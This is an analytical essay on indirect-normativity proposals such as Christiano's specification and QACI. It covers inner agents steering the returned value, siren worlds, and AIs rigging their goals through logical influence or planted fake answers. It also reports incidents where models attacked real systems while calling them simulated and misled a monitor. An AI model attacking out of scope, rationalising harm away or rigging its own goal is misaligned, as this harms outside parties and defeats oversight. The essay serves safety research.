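Score(B) = 0.05(1 − p) + 1.00p = 0.05 + 0.95p

and they are equal when p is 0.5. Below that, the AI chooses A, and the agent has no effect on the choice even if it did win the search.

The agent can steer the outer AI only as far as the AI can predict what the agent would favour. Suppose the AI has a million commands besides A. It knows that the agent would give one of them a score of 1.00 and everything else 0.20, but not which one. The honest program would give each of the million 0.05. Even if p is 0.9, A has the highest expected score, at 0.265, compared with about 0.185 for each of the others.

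This gives some protection, but it may not last. Many different agents would want copies of themselves or more computing power, so their preferences may not be hard to guess. Leake also expects the AI to build a more capable successor, which could put far more effort into finding out what the search returns. Its estimate would then get closer to the agent's actual choice.

### Why more testing may not help

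The researchers could respond by testing the winner for longer. Demski and Garrabrant use a simple problem to show why this might fail. In it, somebody wants a program that prints only 1s, forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Nobody can understand the program's code, so the only way to check it is to watch what it prints.

Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Among programs of length L that ever print 0, the longest delay before the first 0 is a form of the Busy Beaver function of L, which grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. An observer has to watch an arbitrary program of length L for at least that long to be certain that it will never print 0.

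Averaging over all programs of a given length makes little difference. There are exponentially many of them, but the Busy Beaver function divided by an exponential still outgrows every computable function. Favouring fast programs doesn't solve the problem either, since a slightly longer program can take far longer to print the 0.

Unlimited time isn't enough for Christiano's hypothetical person, who could watch past the critical point without being able to tell that they had passed it. A commenter wanted to add a halting oracle to the person's computer, which would settle this toy problem. The person could write a second program that monitors the first and stops at its first 0, then ask the oracle whether the second program ever stops. To do the same for an ethical judge, they would need a precise definition of a catastrophic verdict, and with one they wouldn't need much help from the search.

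Testing has another weakness when the program is an agent. Good performance in machine learning usually means good performance on average, but an agent can save its one bad answer for the moment when it matters most. In the example, the agent could give the panel's answers throughout the test and still rank command B first at the end.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Premise 5 is false if somebody catches the problem before the output becomes the returned value. The researchers could closely inspect the future that a program recommends and reject it if it looks bad. But Stuart Armstrong argues in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* that such inspection becomes less reliable as the search that produced the future becomes more powerful. Christiano's proposal inspired Armstrong's argument.

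Armstrong begins with an evil AI confined to designing future worlds, showing them to human inspectors, and honestly implementing any world they approve. It can choose only which worlds to show. So it designs a *siren world*, which the inspectors find irresistible but which contains enormous suffering at a finer level of detail than they will ever examine.

Armstrong describes a world that he thinks would work on him. At first it looks complicated and wrong, but something about it is intriguing. The longer he studies it, the better he seems to understand his own values, and every doubt leads to a satisfying answer. The AI can do this because the inspectors' criteria are much simpler than a universe. Armstrong uses "criteria" to mean everything the inspectors bring to the task, including their values, their habits of following up a first impression and any tricks they have for finding out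 what is really going on.

He then removes the AI from the scenario. If a siren world is possible, a search through all possible worlds will come across it even though nobody built it.

Armstrong accepts that good worlds may be more common than siren worlds, because a siren world needs both the suffering and a vast apparatus to hide it. But he thinks both would lose to *marketing worlds*, where everything serves to impress the inspector. A marketing world need not hide any deliberate evil. He imagines two superintelligences, one with a population of happy, independent people and the other with puppets that it can make appear to feel anything. If an inspector measures both populations on a scale that the superintelligences know about, the puppets can score higher, because really happy people don't spend all their time proving it to a possible observer.

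Adding more checks doesn't solve this problem. If the researchers use a summary score, then an automated check, then a brief look by a person, a strong search will favour worlds that pass the first two and appeal to the person. The ethical judge in the example won in the same way, by matching the panel's mistakes.

One commenter compared the problem to overfitting, where a statistical model fits chance features of its data and so does badly on new cases. Armstrong agreed that the ideas are close, but said that the search has fitted the wrong target, approval instead of goodness, and may have fitted it very well. The same commenter doubted that anyone could search through whole universes and asked how to be seduced by "a siren that can't sing to me". That is a fair point about people today, but it has less force against these specifications, which give the hypothetical researchers enough computing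 power for the search.

A marketing world can be terrible without any agent having planned it, because the search selects the world for its appearance and the harm is a by-product. Strictly, that makes it a disaster rather than a leak. Even if premises 3 and 4 are false, then, a strong search can still give the researchers a bad goal.

Armstrong proposes searching less hard. People could count a world as acceptable if they would judge it really good, then pick one of those at random. Siren and marketing worlds rank highest, but he expects them to be rare, so a random choice would probably miss them. Suppose a million honest programs in the earlier example score 0.90 and ten agents score 0.95. A search for the highest score always returns an agent. A random choice among all programs that score at least 0.88 returns an agent about once in 100,000 tries. The improvement depends entirely on agents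 being rare among the acceptable programs. The example assumes this, but it may not be true.

He also considers ranking only a small random sample. A thousand worlds would probably include no siren or marketing worlds, but probably no good ones either. He guesses that finding a good world would take a sample of at least a trillion, and the danger grows with the size of the sample. He prefers a commenter's suggestion to stop at the first acceptable world.

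Another option is to compare only futures that people could bring about through a few important decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions give 2^25, or about 33.6 million, possible futures. Armstrong thinks these are too few to be likely to include a marketing world, as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that optimises for the inspectors' approval. Such an AI would reintroduce the strong search that limiting the decisions is meant to avoid.

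### An AI launched during the interval

In QACI, an optimiser could also influence the returned value even if the user runs no program. The counterfactual week takes place in a whole world, with other people and computers, and someone there might launch an unaligned AI before the user finishes. Leake leaves this problem open.

Such an AI could take over the user's computer, read the question and sign its own answer. The formula gives more weight to earlier answers, which protects the user only if the user answers first. Otherwise the weighting helps the AI, since an answer signed on the third day gets about 5.4 times the weight of one signed on the seventh. If the AI prevents the user from answering at all, there is no competing answer in that version of the week.

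The formula also discards answers that don't evaluate to a scoring function, which makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI takes over in 1% of the possible continuations of the week that the formula considers, and always leaves a usable answer. In the other 99%, the user produces a usable answer one time in five. The AI then supplies nearly 5% of the usable answers (0.01 out of 0.208). Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar effect in predictors. If someone asks a predictor for a complete solution to alignment written today, which is very unlikely to exist, it may predict that something strange produced it, such as a malign superintelligence that had tricked everyone.

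A long chain of calls carries less risk of a hostile launch than it would if the weeks were independent, because each week begins from the same Monday. If each week had an independent chance of one in a thousand, a chain of a thousand weeks would have a 63% chance of at least one hostile launch. The real world also has to get through its own version of the week before the operators start the outer AI. If no outsider was close to launching anything that Monday, the same is probably true in the counterfactual versions.

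The user is a more worrying source, because the user's behaviour does change from one version to the next. The file that arrives on Monday can contain software, including the output of a search that an earlier version of the user defined. If the user runs this software on a computer with an internet connection, an agent from the search gets real hardware within the counterfactual world. It could then write the answer itself without having to persuade the user of anything.

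Leake hopes the users will come up with a decision theory that lets them stop worrying about hostile AIs, including ones from Earth. They would have to find it before one of those AIs took over the interval they were working in.

Christiano's person begins alone with a computer, so the risk of someone else launching something dangerous arises only once there are colleagues and simulated Earths. A participant in the 2012 discussion wanted the starting situation to be designed mainly around safeguards that encourage good research and prevent unfriendly AI from appearing inside it. The participant also warned against overengineering it, because the researchers are there to do philosophy that nobody yet understands how to do.

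## How agents behave when they believe their situation is not real

An agent inside a counterfactual can cause a leak only if it prefers some returned values to others, which is the fourth premise above. If an agent learned that it was hypothetical and stopped caring about the outside world, it would have no such preference. But the same discovery could give an agent new aims, or convince it that only the outside world is worth influencing.

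### A person who finds out

The hypothetical researchers would almost certainly discover early on that their situation is not real. Christiano expected the person at his terminal to realise what was going on after finding a computer with apparently unlimited power. The QACI user would find out on opening the file, because a readable question would show that the file isn't random. Only 95 of the 256 possible values of a byte are ordinary printable characters, so a random file has roughly one chance in 10^43 of starting with a hundred of them in a row.

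Christiano gave this in 2012 as an example of how a person's values might change during the process. He wrote that if he learned he was in a clearly hypothetical situation, his "views about the moral relevance of people in hypotheticals would change". He didn't say how, but presumably he meant that such people would matter more to him once he was one of them.

The person could still return a number that guided the outer AI well, but they might also want something for the people around them. After what feels like a century with colleagues from a simulated Earth, they could give a higher score to histories in which the outer AI uses some of its computing power to run those colleagues, who would otherwise exist only in a definition. The people who wrote the specification might approve if they had lived through the same century, or they might think the person had sided with friends. Moral progress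 is hard to tell from partiality here, because the situation changes the person's interests as well as their opinions.

### Steering the parent world

In Leake's Evangelion dialogue, one character worries that the QACI user might go crazy on realising that they are fictional, especially if the user has access to a mathematical oracle. Another replies that the dialogue's characters are fictional too, since they are in a story. They can't escape the story, the character adds, but they can reason about its writer, who is probably someone like them who has a use for the conversation.

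Leake then argues that the future of a fictional world barely matters, because the "parent world" that contains the story probably has far more "realityfluid", Leake's word for how real a world is or how much it counts. Fictional characters should therefore try to steer the parent world, which they can generally do by cooperating with whatever it seems to be doing. Leake thinks some people understand this well enough to act correctly even if they found that they exist only in a superintelligence's deliberations, and claims, through the character, to be one of them.

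If anything, the first step makes leaks more likely, because it gives any agent that accepts it a reason to care about the outside world, whatever the agent wants there. A program that wants copies of itself should prefer copies in the parent world, for the same reason that a kind person should prefer to relieve suffering there.

The second step holds only for some agents. A user who shares the designers' aims can steer the parent world by answering the question well, so cooperation is the best policy. A program with other aims gains from cooperating only until it can choose the answer. The comparison with fiction is also too favourable to QACI. A novelist reads every line and can cut a character who misbehaves. In Leake's scene, one character ends the discussion by erasing everybody's memory of it. The QACI formula, by contrast, passes on a usable answer without anyone reading it.

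The QACI user has a good reason to cooperate because their counterpart in the actual world lives through the same Monday with the same family and friends, and a good answer protects all of them. Colleagues from a simulated Earth may have no counterpart outside the simulation. They could accept that the parent world matters most and still want something there that the authors would hate.

Leake's branching network of calls protects against accidents such as trucks and spilt coffee, because an accident in one version of the week needn't happen in another. It protects less well against panic, because every version of the user is the same person on the same Monday, reacting to the same discovery. If each version had an independent one-in-ten chance of panicking, five parallel calls would all fail only once in 100,000 tries. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the user is the type who always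 panics, all five calls fail together one time in ten. The same goes for a user who loses interest and takes the week off. In either case the user gives no answer, and the formula uses any other signed string it can find.

The operators could rehearse the discovery by giving the user a readable file beforehand and watching what happens. The rehearsal would be informative only if the user believed the discovery was real. Afterwards, the user would have reason to suspect that any readable file was another drill.

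### Four incidents at Anthropic

Christiano and Leake were both guessing about how people would react, and their guesses can't be tested directly because nobody can put a person inside a counterfactual. The closest evidence comes from AI systems that treated real computers and real people as simulated.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret called the flag. The prompts gave a fictional scenario and told the model it had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left a connection open, and over seven runs the models broke into outsiders' systems.

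Anthropic then replayed three of the incidents. A replay restarts a model from a chosen point in the record of its run, usually after researchers have edited what it reads next. Only two of the four models had described their surroundings as a simulation. In the replays, each of the three models stopped in response to different information.

| Model | How its reasoning described the outside systems | What stopped the attack in replays |
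|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | A note that access was prohibited |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | No replay |

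Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to place a malicious package in a public software repository, and succeeded. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes they were all security companies' scanners. One of them exposed its credentials, which the model used to enter a company's live database. Throughout the run, the model mostly described the internet in its reasoning as an elaborate simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in about 1% of cases.

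In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, it considered this explanation too generous, since the model seemed to read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In one set of replays, researchers added signs that the network was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead just as often, about 45% of the time. The flat statement in the table ended its attempts by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

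Mythos 5's stated belief may therefore have been more an excuse than a cause. The internal research model is better evidence that believing a target is unreal can remove a restraint that a model otherwise has. It produced about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning while testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Much later, it recognised a company's name and stopped its attack. Anthropic replayed that moment many times, and the model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of replays, so the original decision was probably lucky. The model always stopped when researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, and never stopped when the inserted sentence said that the internet was simulated.

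The restraint was easy to bypass, though. Researchers asked the same model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said it would not, but in 210 of those 225 it continued with the task anyway, usually after arguing that its current target was simulated.

None of this looks like an attempt to escape for its own sake. In another replay, new instructions let the internal model give up without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. Starting from the point where its target had gone offline, it gave up within four turns every time, which is evidence against a hidden goal of escaping. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the session running. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned exercises. Mythos 5 did cross from a simulated network into the real one, but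 it described the real network as more simulation.

Anthropic also built a fully simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%, and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model treated something as fake in its reasoning. Usually this was the whole environment, but in 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs it was only the people or other parties the model dealt with. Anthropic says that concluding "this is a simulation" appears to make a model more likely to do harm. But the environment was simulated, so a model that reached this conclusion was right and hurt nobody. The percentages don't show whether a model had recognised an unconvincing test or was looking for an excuse to act harmfully.

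### Telling a model that its target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. Its staff had deliberately left internet access on for a hacking test and switched off some safety filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 of 122 runs in which a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

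Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". To test whether it attacked them because it believed they were not real, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the model submitted the code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that a model relies on during long tasks. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The researchers then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the responses to its actions. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

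With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it went on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

If the model attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, correcting that belief should have stopped the attack. Perhaps the corrections changed what the model said under questioning but not what it relied on while working, or perhaps the belief contributed little to the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They don't claim to have established this, because that would require detailed knowledge of how Anthropic trained the model.

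Mythos 5 wasn't the only model with this problem. Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. In the replays where a model attacked, it mentioned possible harm in its reasoning 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model, so many of the attacks came with no written argument that the victim was unreal.

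When models did argue about whether the maintainer was real, they gave 15 kinds of justification that the researchers listed as clearly invalid, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too.

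These replays were also simulations, so they have the same weakness as Anthropic's exercise. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The seventh model in the comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, was the only one that didn't attack. Its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement.

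A model that concludes its situation isn't real can behave worse, if it thinks it is in an exercise where harm doesn't count, or better, if it thinks someone is examining its conduct. Leake's cooperative character is closer to the second case, because it assumes that somebody outside has a purpose and is paying attention. The same assumption might make an inner optimiser behave well, but only until its treacherous turn.

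### Unreal surroundings and an unreal self

The models in these incidents questioned whether their surroundings were real, while a hypothetical agent has to consider whether it is real itself. None of the models was evaluating a formal counterfactual or trying to influence a world beyond the one it described. They also had network connections, but a hypothetical agent can act only through its answer.

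The evidence therefore concerns restraint and has very little to do with motive. Mythos 5 and the internal research model kept pursuing the flag while describing the world around them as fake, because the flag was still worth having if the world was fake. An agent that wanted something in the parent world could likewise go on wanting it after learning that it was itself hypothetical. Nothing in the incidents suggests that agents found by a search would have such a want, but the incidents also give no support to the hope that an inner optimiser will give up when it discovers that it is hypothetical.

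The Mythos 5 incident is directly relevant to hypothetical researchers who try to judge a program by reading its reasoning. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, an AI that reviews records of other models' work for dangerous conduct, on the incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor, like the model, had accepted the claim that everything was simulated. A program inside a counterfactual could make the same claim truthfully, so its readers would have even more reason to accept it.

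The researchers could also become careless. On Leake's view, the future of their own world barely matters, so they may see little point in keeping risky software off its networks. That would be a mistake even on Leake's terms, because an AI that escaped during the week could write the answer in the user's place. While the question is open, the parent world's fate therefore depends on the fictional world's security. Leake may well see this and act on it, but a frightened or less careful user might not think beyond the idea that nothing around them is real.

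The user could also wrongly believe that they are hypothetical. If an intruder replaced the random file with a readable question, the real user would conclude that they were in the counterfactual. They might then spend a week taking risks with the real world because they thought it barely mattered.

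## Whether the outer AI can influence its own specification

The outer AI, like the inner optimisers, could gain from a different returned value, because some goals are easier to satisfy than others and it would do better with an easy one.

Suppose the specification will turn out to contain goal A or goal B, with even odds. The AI can score at most 100 on A and 10 on B. If nothing it does affects which goal holds, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. If it can ensure that the goal is A, it gets 100, so it should be willing to give up as much as 45 points to do so, regardless of which goal people actually want.

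QACI caps every score at 1, but that doesn't remove the incentive. The AI would still prefer a scoring function that gives 1 to almost any command over one that gives at most 0.1 to any command it can think of.

### Rigging by ordinary means

The AI might change the answer through ordinary cause and effect. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes how an agent that learns its values by asking questions could do this. It could choose whom to ask, or wait until the person answering is tired. In an extreme case, it could take over the communication channel and send itself the answer it wants.

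The outer AI could also avoid asking what it should value. Armstrong imagines an agent that is evenly split on whether it should bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask somebody which is right. It has already worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, and one cake is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split and causes three deaths, which it counts as 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

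A rational agent can't do this with ordinary facts. If it knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince it of something, it should already believe it today. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics":

E[P(C(u) | s, a)] = P(C(u) | s)

Here C(u) is the claim that u is the correct utility function, a is any action and s is any factual statement. The rule requires that no action change the agent's confidence in u on average, even if the agent supposes that s is true.

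The rule includes s to close a loophole. Suppose the agent will soon learn which of cake and death is easy (it can produce three) and which is hard (it can produce only one). If it stays evenly split over which is right, it will make three of the easy one and value them at 1.5 in total. If somebody is about to tell it that the hard one is right, it can expect only 1, so it has a reason to avoid that person. A rule based only on the agent's odds between cake and death would miss this problem, because those odds are even the whole time.

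Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give two definitions for this kind of problem. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's behaviour can't change the average of the goals it might learn, weighted by their probabilities. It is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each goal R in each possible environment μ, such that

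P(R | h) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ,

where h is the full history of what the agent did and saw. The history affects the goal only by showing which environment the agent is in.

Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. Being a banker is worth 10 points and being a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if that meant losing a point under both goals, because the remaining 9 points are still more than the 1 from asking the father.

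An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Each colour still has an even chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

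Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is rich enough. But the uninfluenceable process may involve goals nobody chose. In one version of the career example, if both parents say "banker", the equivalent goal is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward.

They also show how to use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope during the next hour, the agent can write the reward itself. It can't do that if the reward is the one somebody wrote an hour ago, or the one somebody would have written if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent could still put its own message in the envelope, but that message would give it no evidence about what somebody would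 have written in the counterfactual.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid, where an agent could walk to either parent and then collect money or a stethoscope. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent adopted the goal named by the first parent it reached, and was evenly split between the two goals until then. The counterfactual agent's goal was the one the mother would name, and the scores below use that goal for both agents.

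| What the agents knew beforehand | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker", the father "doctor" | Walked to the mother first, then took the money: 9.5 | Went straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money: −0.1, though by its own count it got 4.9 | Took the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Nothing about either answer | Asked the father, who was nearer: 2.45 on average, though it counted 5.2 | Asked the mother: 5.0 on average |

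The second row is cake or death again. The agent could predict the answer, didn't like it, and avoided hearing it.

### What causal diagrams can rule out

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study the same incentives with causal influence diagrams. These diagrams represent the agent's decisions, the state of the world and the agent's reward as variables, with arrows from each variable to those it can directly affect. An agent can use a variable to increase its reward only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that variable, to the reward. If the designers remove every such path, the agent has no incentive to use the variable this way, however capable it is. If a path remains, the agent may or may not have that incentive.

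The paper analyses two uninfluenceable designs. In the first, the agent pursues the goal the user intends and treats whatever the user says as evidence about it. In the second, it pursues the goal it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. Under the paper's assumptions, the only reason either agent has to interfere with the user's input is to make it more informative.

Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent guided by what the user would have said under a safe policy might forcefully interrogate the user to learn more. An AI following QACI might have a similar motive to study the real user very closely, since the user's brain is good evidence about what they would have written. The counterfactual design can also lead the agent to ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

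This makes it hard to design a learning process that is uninfluenceable but that overseers can still correct. Armstrong and colleagues think that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. The designers therefore have to get a great deal right in advance, including the exact meaning of "asking" and "parent".

Papers from 2026 still assume that an AI might manipulate the people who set its goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent will treat these people as part of its environment and shape them like anything else in it. This fairly describes a standard reward maximiser but not all agents, since Everitt and colleagues found designs that lack the incentive to manipulate people. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) considers systems that learn from people over time and inevitably affect what those people want. It proposes using people's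 higher-order preferences to restrict which policies such a system may follow. QACI doesn't need this restriction because it fixes the goal before the AI starts.

### Influence without a signal

The proofs and diagrams assume that the agent can affect its goal only by changing something in the world. They don't cover the case where the hypothetical researchers predict the AI's behaviour before choosing its goal.

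In that case the AI has *logical influence*, which means that the result of a fixed computation depends on an agent's choice because the computation models the agent. Two identical calculators in sealed rooms show the same answer to 7 × 8, although neither affects the other. If one were an agent that knew about the other, it could reason that the other calculator would display whatever it displayed.

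Suppose the researchers are undecided between goals A and B, so they model the AI to see how it would behave if they chose B. If it would work hard, they will toss a coin between the two goals. If it would neglect B and achieve nothing, they will return A, because there is little point in giving an AI a goal it won't pursue. An AI that would work hard on B can then expect a score of 55, as before, while one that would neglect B always gets A and scores 100.

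The AI may not know whether the researchers will model it. Let m be the probability that they do, and suppose that otherwise they just toss the coin. Neglecting B would then give the AI 100 if the coin chose A and 0 if it chose B, for an average of 50. Its overall expectation is

100m + 50(1 − m) = 50 + 50m,

which exceeds 55 once m is greater than 0.1. In this example, a one-in-ten chance that the researchers are watching and will give in is enough to make neglect worthwhile.

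An AI that considered only the causal effects of its actions wouldn't behave like this. It would regard the goal as already settled, and if B is the goal, working hard on B always beats neglecting it. The strategy also requires an AI that would carry out its threat. If it would start working as soon as it learned that B was its goal, the researchers would see this in an accurate model of it and have no reason to switch to A. Some decision theories do recommend choosing a policy in advance and sticking to it, including updateless decision theory, which came up in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's proposal.

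Christiano's specification wouldn't work with an AI that ignores logical influence, though such an AI might seem safest. The specification returns a constant number, so an AI that considered only causal effects would conclude that it couldn't change that number and had no reason to behave well. QACI has an advantage here because its AI can treat the scoring function as given and look for the action that scores highest.

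### The reverse AI box

A commenter in the 2012 discussion worried about "acausal control", which is another name for logical influence. The commenter later said it seemed "a pretty strong argument" against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of object the hypothetical human returned.

Another participant replied that the outer AI can't control a program that takes no input from it. The participant called this "a kind of reverse AI box problem", because the hypothetical researchers have to stop the AI getting in rather than out. The program containing them should therefore take no input at all and return its result blindly. The researchers also shouldn't run the outer AI themselves, but the participant didn't think this was an additional problem, since they shouldn't run any other unfriendly AI either.

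This deals with only part of the objection. An agent found by a search has to get its output into the returned value, but the outer AI can have logical influence even if the researchers never run it. They only need to predict how it would behave and adjust their answer accordingly. In the example, a short proof that the AI would neglect B would have the same effect on their answer as a full simulation showing it.

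Christiano replied that the researchers would shut the AI out only until they were powerful enough, and would then let it in "because this is how you control it". In his plan, they return a score for a history that includes the AI's actions, so their definition has to refer to the AI somehow.

The participant who had proposed the reverse box then said that the AI is supposed to control the final value by behaving well, but not to control the researchers while they are deciding how to define that value. In the example, the AI may raise its score by working harder on B, but it shouldn't be able to replace B with A. Armstrong and colleagues make much the same distinction between pursuing a goal and rigging it.

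A further comment suggested that Christiano would see this distinction as a safety heuristic, which the researchers could drop once they understood enough theory. They might then partly simulate the AI to compare what it would do under different definitions, since a definition that looks good on paper might lead this particular AI to do something terrible. But whenever the researchers change the definition because of what they see, the AI's behaviour has helped determine its goal.

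The researchers could decide beforehand not to reward threats. If they would choose B whether or not the AI neglected it, neglect would gain the AI nothing. But an AI might also achieve nothing on B because B is impossible, in which case the researchers ought to change the goal. To tell the two cases apart, they would have to understand why the AI behaves as it does. They have plenty of time for this, but they would need to succeed before letting its behaviour affect their answer.

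### QACI's defences

Leake begins with an AI that, while running, asks a user what to do. A character in the dialogue points out that the AI would manipulate the user or the interface to get the answer that made its job easiest. Leake's main remedy is to have the user's week end before the AI starts, so the AI can't deceive or threaten the user during it, just as the agent in the envelope example can't change what somebody wrote an hour ago.

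The drawback is that the AI follows what the user would have said that week, even if people change their minds later. Leake replies that a reasonable user would lock in only very general commitments, such as letting people reflect and choose their own values. That could work, but only if the user thinks to provide for later correction in time, because nothing anyone says after the launch will add it to the goal.

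An interval in the past also doesn't protect against logical influence, because people can make predictions about an AI that doesn't exist yet. The QACI user knows that the operators plan to start one and may have seen its code.

The designers also write the first question, because if the AI wrote it, it could search for wording that would manipulate the user into giving a convenient answer. In later calls, however, the user writes the questions and might include the output of a program that simulates the outer AI. The AI would then have written part of the question.

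Leake adds that the mathematical expression should be deterministic and ignore all input, so that its true result is "fully predetermined" and the AI can't hijack it. This prevents anyone from giving the expression false input while the AI is running, but the result can still depend on the AI. For example, the expression "1 if this AI's first command contains an even number of letters, and 0 otherwise" takes no input and has only one value, but the AI determines that value by choosing its first command. QACI's expression covers whole histories of possible worlds, including the one where the AI acts. In 2012 a commenter on Christiano's proposal similarly pointed out that a definition can implicitly include the AI, through something like the universal prior.

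The AI could exploit this by staging a fake interval. The random file is practically impossible to guess, but it is easy to copy, and the AI's goal refers to it explicitly. After launch, the AI could simulate an office containing copies of the file and both observations, with a simulated user who gives the answer it wants. The formula's main protection is that it selects the earliest place where the file appears.

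Faking only the answer is less straightforward. The formula looks for answers in the future of the counterfactual week, where the real AI can't put anything. But the operators in that world may start their own copy of the AI when the week ends. The copy runs the same program, so if the real AI would plant fake answers, the copy will too. This is also logical influence, and it doesn't depend on the user modelling the AI, because the formula already models it. The user could try to persuade the operators in the counterfactual not to start their copy.

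Signatures don't prevent either kind of fake, because the AI could produce the signatures too. A hash that takes a lot of computation would slow the AI down, but perhaps not for long. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to protect a reward process indefinitely as agents become more capable.

The version of the formula in the dialogue keeps only the earliest match for each method of finding an answer, so if a method can find both the user's answer and a later fake, the formula keeps the user's.

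Some methods may not find the user's answer. A method might look for data stored in a format that nobody used that week, and the first match could be a fake that an AI made to fit the method. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted methods, and 600 of them find the user's answer. If an AI plants fakes for the other 400, it controls 40% of the result.

The damage this would do depends on the scores. Suppose the user's scoring function gives 0.85 to a command that starts medical research and 0.05 to one that hands control to the author of the fakes, while the fakes give 0 to the research command and 1 to the takeover. If the fakes have 40% of the weight, the research command totals 0.51 and the takeover 0.43. The takeover wins once the fakes have more than about 44%. Leake doesn't estimate how much weight they would have.

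An outer AI that treated its scoring function as given would have no reason to plant fakes, but Leake leaves the outer AI's decision theory open, so it might not reason that way. Somebody else could also launch an AI with its own aims in the counterfactual future, and that AI would have a reason to plant fakes regardless of how the outer AI reasons. Agents in other possible worlds would have a reason too, even if nobody on Earth launched such an AI.

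## Hostile agents found by the specification's own search

Agents in other possible worlds could interfere with a specification even if the hypothetical researchers never run a program. Christiano's specification defines a person as the simplest model that fits some data, and QACI looks for a random file in every world its formula considers. Both involve a search over programs, some of which describe worlds with inhabitants. If those inhabitants could get the search to pick their world, they could choose the outer AI's goal.

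### Giving short programs more weight

The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where some data came from. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^−n, the chance of producing it with n coin tosses, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict what comes next, one discards the programs whose output doesn't match the data so far and compares the weights of the rest.

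Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit. An 8-bit program continues with 0 and an 11-bit program continues with 1. Their weights are 1/256 and 1/2048, so the next digit is 0 with probability 8/9.

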